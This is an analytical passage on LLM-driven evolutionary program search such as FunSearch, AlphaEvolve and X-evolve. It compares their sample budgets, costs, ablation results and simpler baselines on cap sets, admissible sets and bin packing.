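In bin packing, the choice of data gave the search the most information, because the search fitted the OR rule's cutoffs to that data. FunSearch also started from best fit, so it did not have to find a good human-designed rule itself.

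Experiments with AlphaEvolve show how much a small piece of human knowledge can change a search. Georgiev and colleagues used it to search for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of $q \log q$ of the plane's $q^2$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found several ways to do so.

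On another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The usual measure is the square of the set's size divided by *n*, and lower is better. Given only the target, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem.

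## What the search budget and the evolutionary method contributed

Even with a helpful skeleton, FunSearch needed around a million samples to produce its results, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, and about two million for the full symmetric I(15,10). The I(15,10) search would need about a month of sampling and more than ten months of evaluation on a single graphics processor and a single processor core. With 15 graphics processors and five servers, it takes two days.

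Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that renting this hardware on Google Cloud would cost $800 to $1,400, and that the search would use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity. For two million samples, the rental comes to 0.04 to 0.07 cents per program. But the estimate assumes StarCoder as the language model, and none of StarCoder's five runs found the full set, I(15,10). If Codey cost the same to run, its success rate of two in five would put the average cost of one full set at $2,000 to $3,500.

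### How many runs a discovery takes

Success rates varied widely between problems. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the reported counts.

| Target | Successful runs | Success rate | Runs for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-point cap set | 4 of 140 | 2.9% | 80 |
| Full I(12,7), symmetry not required | 3 of 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Full symmetric I(15,10) | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 |

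If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* runs all fail is $(1-p)^k$. For the cap set, which had 4 successes in 140 runs, this is $(136/140)^k$, which first drops below 10% at *k* = 80. Four successes give only a rough estimate of the true rate, though. Rates from about 0.8% to 7% are compatible with them, so the number of runs needed to reach that 10% threshold could be as low as 30 or as high as 300.

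Five runs on the eight-dimensional problem would have had only a 13% chance of finding a 512-point set. At a million samples per run and the StarCoder price, 80 runs would cost between $32,000 and $56,000, which a large company can afford but is a lot for most mathematics departments.

The admissible sets were much easier to find than the 512-point set, which needed repeated runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues made five runs each for I(12,7), the symmetric I(15,10) and the partial A(24,17). All 15 runs beat the old lower bound on *C*, so a single run would have been enough for some improvement.

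### Removing parts of the evolutionary method

The low success rate on the cap set would also have made it a poor choice for testing FunSearch's components. With five runs per version, the complete system would usually have failed every time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change that halved its success rate, a test would need about 1,600 runs of each version.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the symmetric I(15,10) instead. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much worse it does. Three of these concerned the evolutionary method:

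| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | the model could not combine two programs | 1 of 5 |
| Single island | all programs evolved in one population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt contained only the starting function | 0 of 5 |

The FunSearch paper also plots the average size of the largest set found so far, over about 2.5 million programs. The complete system did best on this measure. The version without evolution and the version that had to write the whole ordered list of vectors were among the worst. The single-island version produced large sets but never the full-size one.

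The version without evolution shows what the same model can do by repeated guessing. Every sample started from a function that returns 0, so the model had to write a very good function in a single attempt.

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to find a good function without building on earlier programs. Suppose the function needs five changes, and one sample in a thousand makes the next one. If each change raises the score by itself, a search that keeps improvements needs about 5,000 samples, while a search that has to make all five changes at once needs about $10^{15}$. Real changes are not this separate, and some help only in combination, but the advantage of building on earlier programs doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

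The evidence for islands and for two-program prompts is weaker. One-program prompts succeeded in one run out of five, which is compatible with the complete system's two in five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that one-program prompts were also less successful on the eight-dimensional cap set, but they give no figures. The single island succeeded in none of its five runs, which would happen about 8% of the time even if its true success rate were 40%.

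Pooling the ablations gives slightly stronger evidence. The three versions that lacked islands, evolution or the usual skeleton failed in all 15 of their runs, while the complete system succeeded in two of its five. If all four versions were equally good, both successes would fall among the complete system's runs about 5% of the time. This suggests that at least one of the three components matters, though the average sizes had already indicated this more clearly.

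The average sizes have their own problem. If one run misses the largest group of 243 vectors, the five-run average drops by almost 50.

### A one-parent search at the same budget

The ablations compare FunSearch with versions of itself that have parts removed. They don't show whether a method designed to be much simpler would have done as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024), using a method that keeps only the best program so far. It prompts the model with that program to get a new one, and replaces the old program if the new one scores higher. It uses no islands, clusters or temperatures.

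The study compared this one-parent search with FunSearch, with plain repeated sampling from the starting prompt, and with two other evolutionary systems, *Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH) and ReEvo. ReEvo has the model comment on why earlier programs did well or badly, and uses those comments in later prompts. Each method got five runs of 10,000 samples with each of seven language models. The test problems included the admissible set A(15,10) and both kinds of bin-packing data.

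The figures below are distances from the best known result, so lower is better. Each is an average over the seven models, using the best of each model's five runs.

| Method | Admissible set | Bin packing, OR | Bin packing, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 9.0% | 6.7% | 1.08% |
| EoH | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.68% |
| ReEvo | 6.6% | 6.3% | 0.67% |
| FunSearch | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.63% |
| One-parent search | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.68% |

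The one-parent search beat FunSearch with five of the seven models on the admissible set, five on the OR data and three on the Weibull data. At this budget, FunSearch's more complex method had no clear advantage over the one-parent search, which can be written in about ten lines of pseudocode.

Building on earlier programs helped on the admissible set and the Weibull data. Zhang and colleagues report that 500 samples of one-parent search usually beat 10,000 plain samples. Drawing up to 100,000 plain samples from GPT-3.5 hardly improved its best programs. This agrees with FunSearch's own ablation. On the OR data, however, none of the evolutionary methods had a significant advantage over plain sampling.

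The islands may still help in longer searches. This comparison used 10,000 samples, about a hundredth of FunSearch's normal budget. Ten islands get only about 1,000 samples each, while the one-parent search uses all 10,000 to improve its best program. Islands are meant to help when a search gets stuck, and a short search may end before that happens.

Second, the table counts only the best of five runs, which favors a method with erratic results. With Claude 3 Opus, the one-parent search produced the best admissible set in the comparison, only 4.5% short of the full size. But its average shortfall over the five runs was 9.4%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. FunSearch's average shortfall with the same model was 7.5%, and its runs varied much less. Islands could reduce the risk of a bad run, which matters less to someone who can do many runs and needs only one to succeed.

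The admissible-set results also show that finding a new bound on *C* took little searching by this stage. The smallest set that plain sampling contributed to the table has 2,718 of the 3,003 possible vectors, well above the roughly 2,230 needed to beat the record from before FunSearch. An ordinary model could therefore improve on that record with 10,000 guesses and no evolution.

The skeleton is probably why 10,000 samples were enough to come within a few percent of the full set. Every gap in the published results is a multiple of three vectors, which is what a search restricted to symmetric sets would produce. If the search was restricted in this way, the skeleton already had FunSearch's symmetry built in. No method in the comparison found the full set in 10,000 samples. FunSearch found it in two runs out of five, using two million samples.

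### Newer models and even simpler baselines

Elaborate search methods seem to matter less with more recent models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem.

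The first baseline was plain repeated sampling. The second generated a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asked for another batch. Both baselines used scores only to pick the best program at the end, not to guide the search.

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. In a separate test on ten optimization problems, with only 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

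The apparent conflict with FunSearch's ablation, in which removing evolution made the results much worse, probably arises because the programs do different jobs. FunSearch's priority function only ranks vectors for the skeleton, while a program for the AlphaEvolve problems can contain its own numerical search. A strong model can write a competent search on its first attempt, which leaves less for evolution to improve. Gideoni and colleagues did not test cap sets or bin packing, so their results don't show that plain sampling would have found the 512-point set.

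The small budgets clearly fell short on some problems. On the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. Given how much FunSearch's results varied between runs, a single run is weak evidence for ranking two methods on any one problem.

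Their more useful finding may be how much the search space matters. On the uncertainty inequality, one of the problems, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and allowed a larger class of functions. All three methods they tested on the new version reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

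Most of the improvement in FunSearch's bound on *C* also came after people changed what the system was searching for, although they made the search space smaller rather than larger.

Prompts can distort comparisons in the same way. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result and several hints about good arrangements. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Three runs per prompt is a very small sample, but Gideoni and colleagues have good reason to insist that competing methods receive the same prompt.

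### Bin packing with far fewer samples

The million-sample budget looks least necessary for bin packing. *Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH) reports that a search using 2,000 requests to GPT-3.5 produced a rule about as good as FunSearch's on Weibull data. Both rules had an excess of 0.80% on new lists of 5,000 items. EoH's rule did better on lists of 1,000 items (2.24% against 3.78%), and FunSearch's did better on lists of 10,000 (0.33% against 0.61%).

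EoH evolves descriptions alongside the code and gives the model five different instructions, such as designing a rule unlike the earlier ones or adjusting only the numbers. In three repeated runs, the full system averaged 0.66% on lists of 5,000 items. A version that used only code averaged 2.57%, no better than the 2.44% from 10,000 plain samples. These figures suggest that better prompts greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

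But FunSearch may not have needed a million samples for this problem either, at least on the Weibull data. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it reached an excess of between 0.59% and 0.71% on Weibull lists of 5,000 items with only 10,000 samples, depending on the model. The published rule's excess on lists of that length was 0.68%. The comparison is rough because the lists were different and the newer figures are the best of five runs.

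The results on the OR data are less clear. In the same comparison, FunSearch's best excess with 10,000 samples ranged from 5.65% to 6.98% on lists of 250 items. On the public lists of that length, the original rule had an excess of 4.19% and best fit had 6.06%. A short search therefore seems to do little better than best fit. However, Zhang and colleagues started every method from an arbitrary function written by a language model, whereas the original search started from best fit.

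*X-evolve* used only about 100 calls to a language model to find a rule with an excess of 4.43% on OR2 and 2.45% on OR4, within a quarter of a percentage point of FunSearch's on both. The models it used came out after FunSearch's rules were public, so their training data may have included those rules or discussions of them.

### The 512-point set in 20,000 calls

A small budget was not enough for the eight-dimensional cap set in tests by Ellenberg and colleagues, where none of the 56 short runs got past 448 points. *X-evolve*, however, reports that three of its five runs reached 512 points, each with a limit of 20,000 calls. If its true success rate were the same as FunSearch's, a result this good would be extremely unlikely (a *p*-value of about 0.0007). At the prices of a cheap commercial model, 20,000 calls cost about $18.

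The cause of the difference is much harder to identify. One possibility is *X-evolve*'s use of templates, which are programs with adjustable parts that it tunes between calls. The researchers measured the effect of templates on another problem, which concerns code words for a noisy channel with 13 symbols. The search reached a high score in fewer than 11 calls with templates and needed more than 2,854 without them. But templates did not greatly reduce the number of programs the search had to test. One version with templates took 1.4 million tests to reach its best average result.

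The method therefore replaces calls to the language model with evaluations, which usually take much less compute. Comparing it with FunSearch by calls alone overstates the compute saved, because FunSearch evaluates each sample only once.

*X-evolve* also started with a valuable hint. Its cap set prompt tells the model that the score depends on relationships between certain entries of a vector, including an entry and the one at the same position counted from the other end. FunSearch's 512-point program compares these same pairs, but FunSearch had to discover that idea itself. *X-evolve* tested the same hint on two other problems, and it helped with a symmetric admissible set but made the search for code words worse.

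*X-evolve* provides some evidence on whether restarts help, because it repeats the cap set experiment without them. Its method runs four searches in parallel and, every 3,200 calls, restarts the two with the lowest scores. The five runs with restarts ended at 512, 464, 512, 512 and 449 points. The five without ended at 450, 496, 464, 464 and 450. Only runs with restarts reached 512, and three of the five did. This could still be chance, but the results fit the idea that searches on this problem get stuck and need a fresh start.

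FunSearch resets its weaker islands for the same reason, but it fills them with copies of a successful program. *X-evolve* restarts them from scratch, arguing that repeated copying eventually spreads one program's descendants to every island. If that program can't lead to 512 points, the whole run fails. This could be one reason FunSearch's success rate was so low despite its ten islands, though nobody has tested it by changing only FunSearch's reset rule. *X-evolve* also notes that Ellenberg and colleagues got better results from eight small runs than from one large one.

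### Whether stronger models reduce the number of samples

Within a fixed search method, a larger model has not reliably needed fewer samples. *X-evolve* measured how many calls different models needed to match the best known result for the 13-symbol code words:

| Model | Average calls over three runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 1,488 | 1,037 to 2,141 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 2,049 | 736 to 4,199 |
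| Qwen2.5 Coder (32 billion) | 1,381 | 503 to 2,507 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 2,071 | 456 to 3,680 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (7 billion) | 796 | 147 to 1,181 |

The smallest model in the table had the best average. With three runs per model and such wide ranges, this doesn't show that it was the best, but there is no sign that larger models did better. A sixth model, with 8 billion parameters, failed to reach the target within 10,000 calls in any run. It often didn't follow the instructions about marking the adjustable parts.

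Zhang and colleagues found much the same with plain sampling. Across their four problems, the best programs from GPT-4 were 4.44% from the best known results, and those from a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama were 4.32% from them. Only UniXcoder, a much older and smaller model, was far behind, at 9.15%. The choice of model mattered more in *Evolution of Heuristics*. GPT-3.5 averaged an excess of 0.66% on the Weibull data, while a DeepSeek model averaged 1.41% with the same number of requests.

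In these experiments, the model mostly writes a short function and the skeleton supplies everything else, so a stronger model has little opportunity to use its extra abilities. AlphaEvolve gives it more opportunity and needs far fewer samples, but each sampled program may run a long search of its own. As with *X-evolve*, this moves some of the work from the language model to the processors that run its programs.

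The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of how much computing the two systems need. A fair test of whether better models can replace a large search budget would run FunSearch on the eight-dimensional cap set with its original prompt and skeleton, changing only the model and the number of samples. The test would also need a model trained before December 2023, or some other way to ensure that the model had not already seen the answer.
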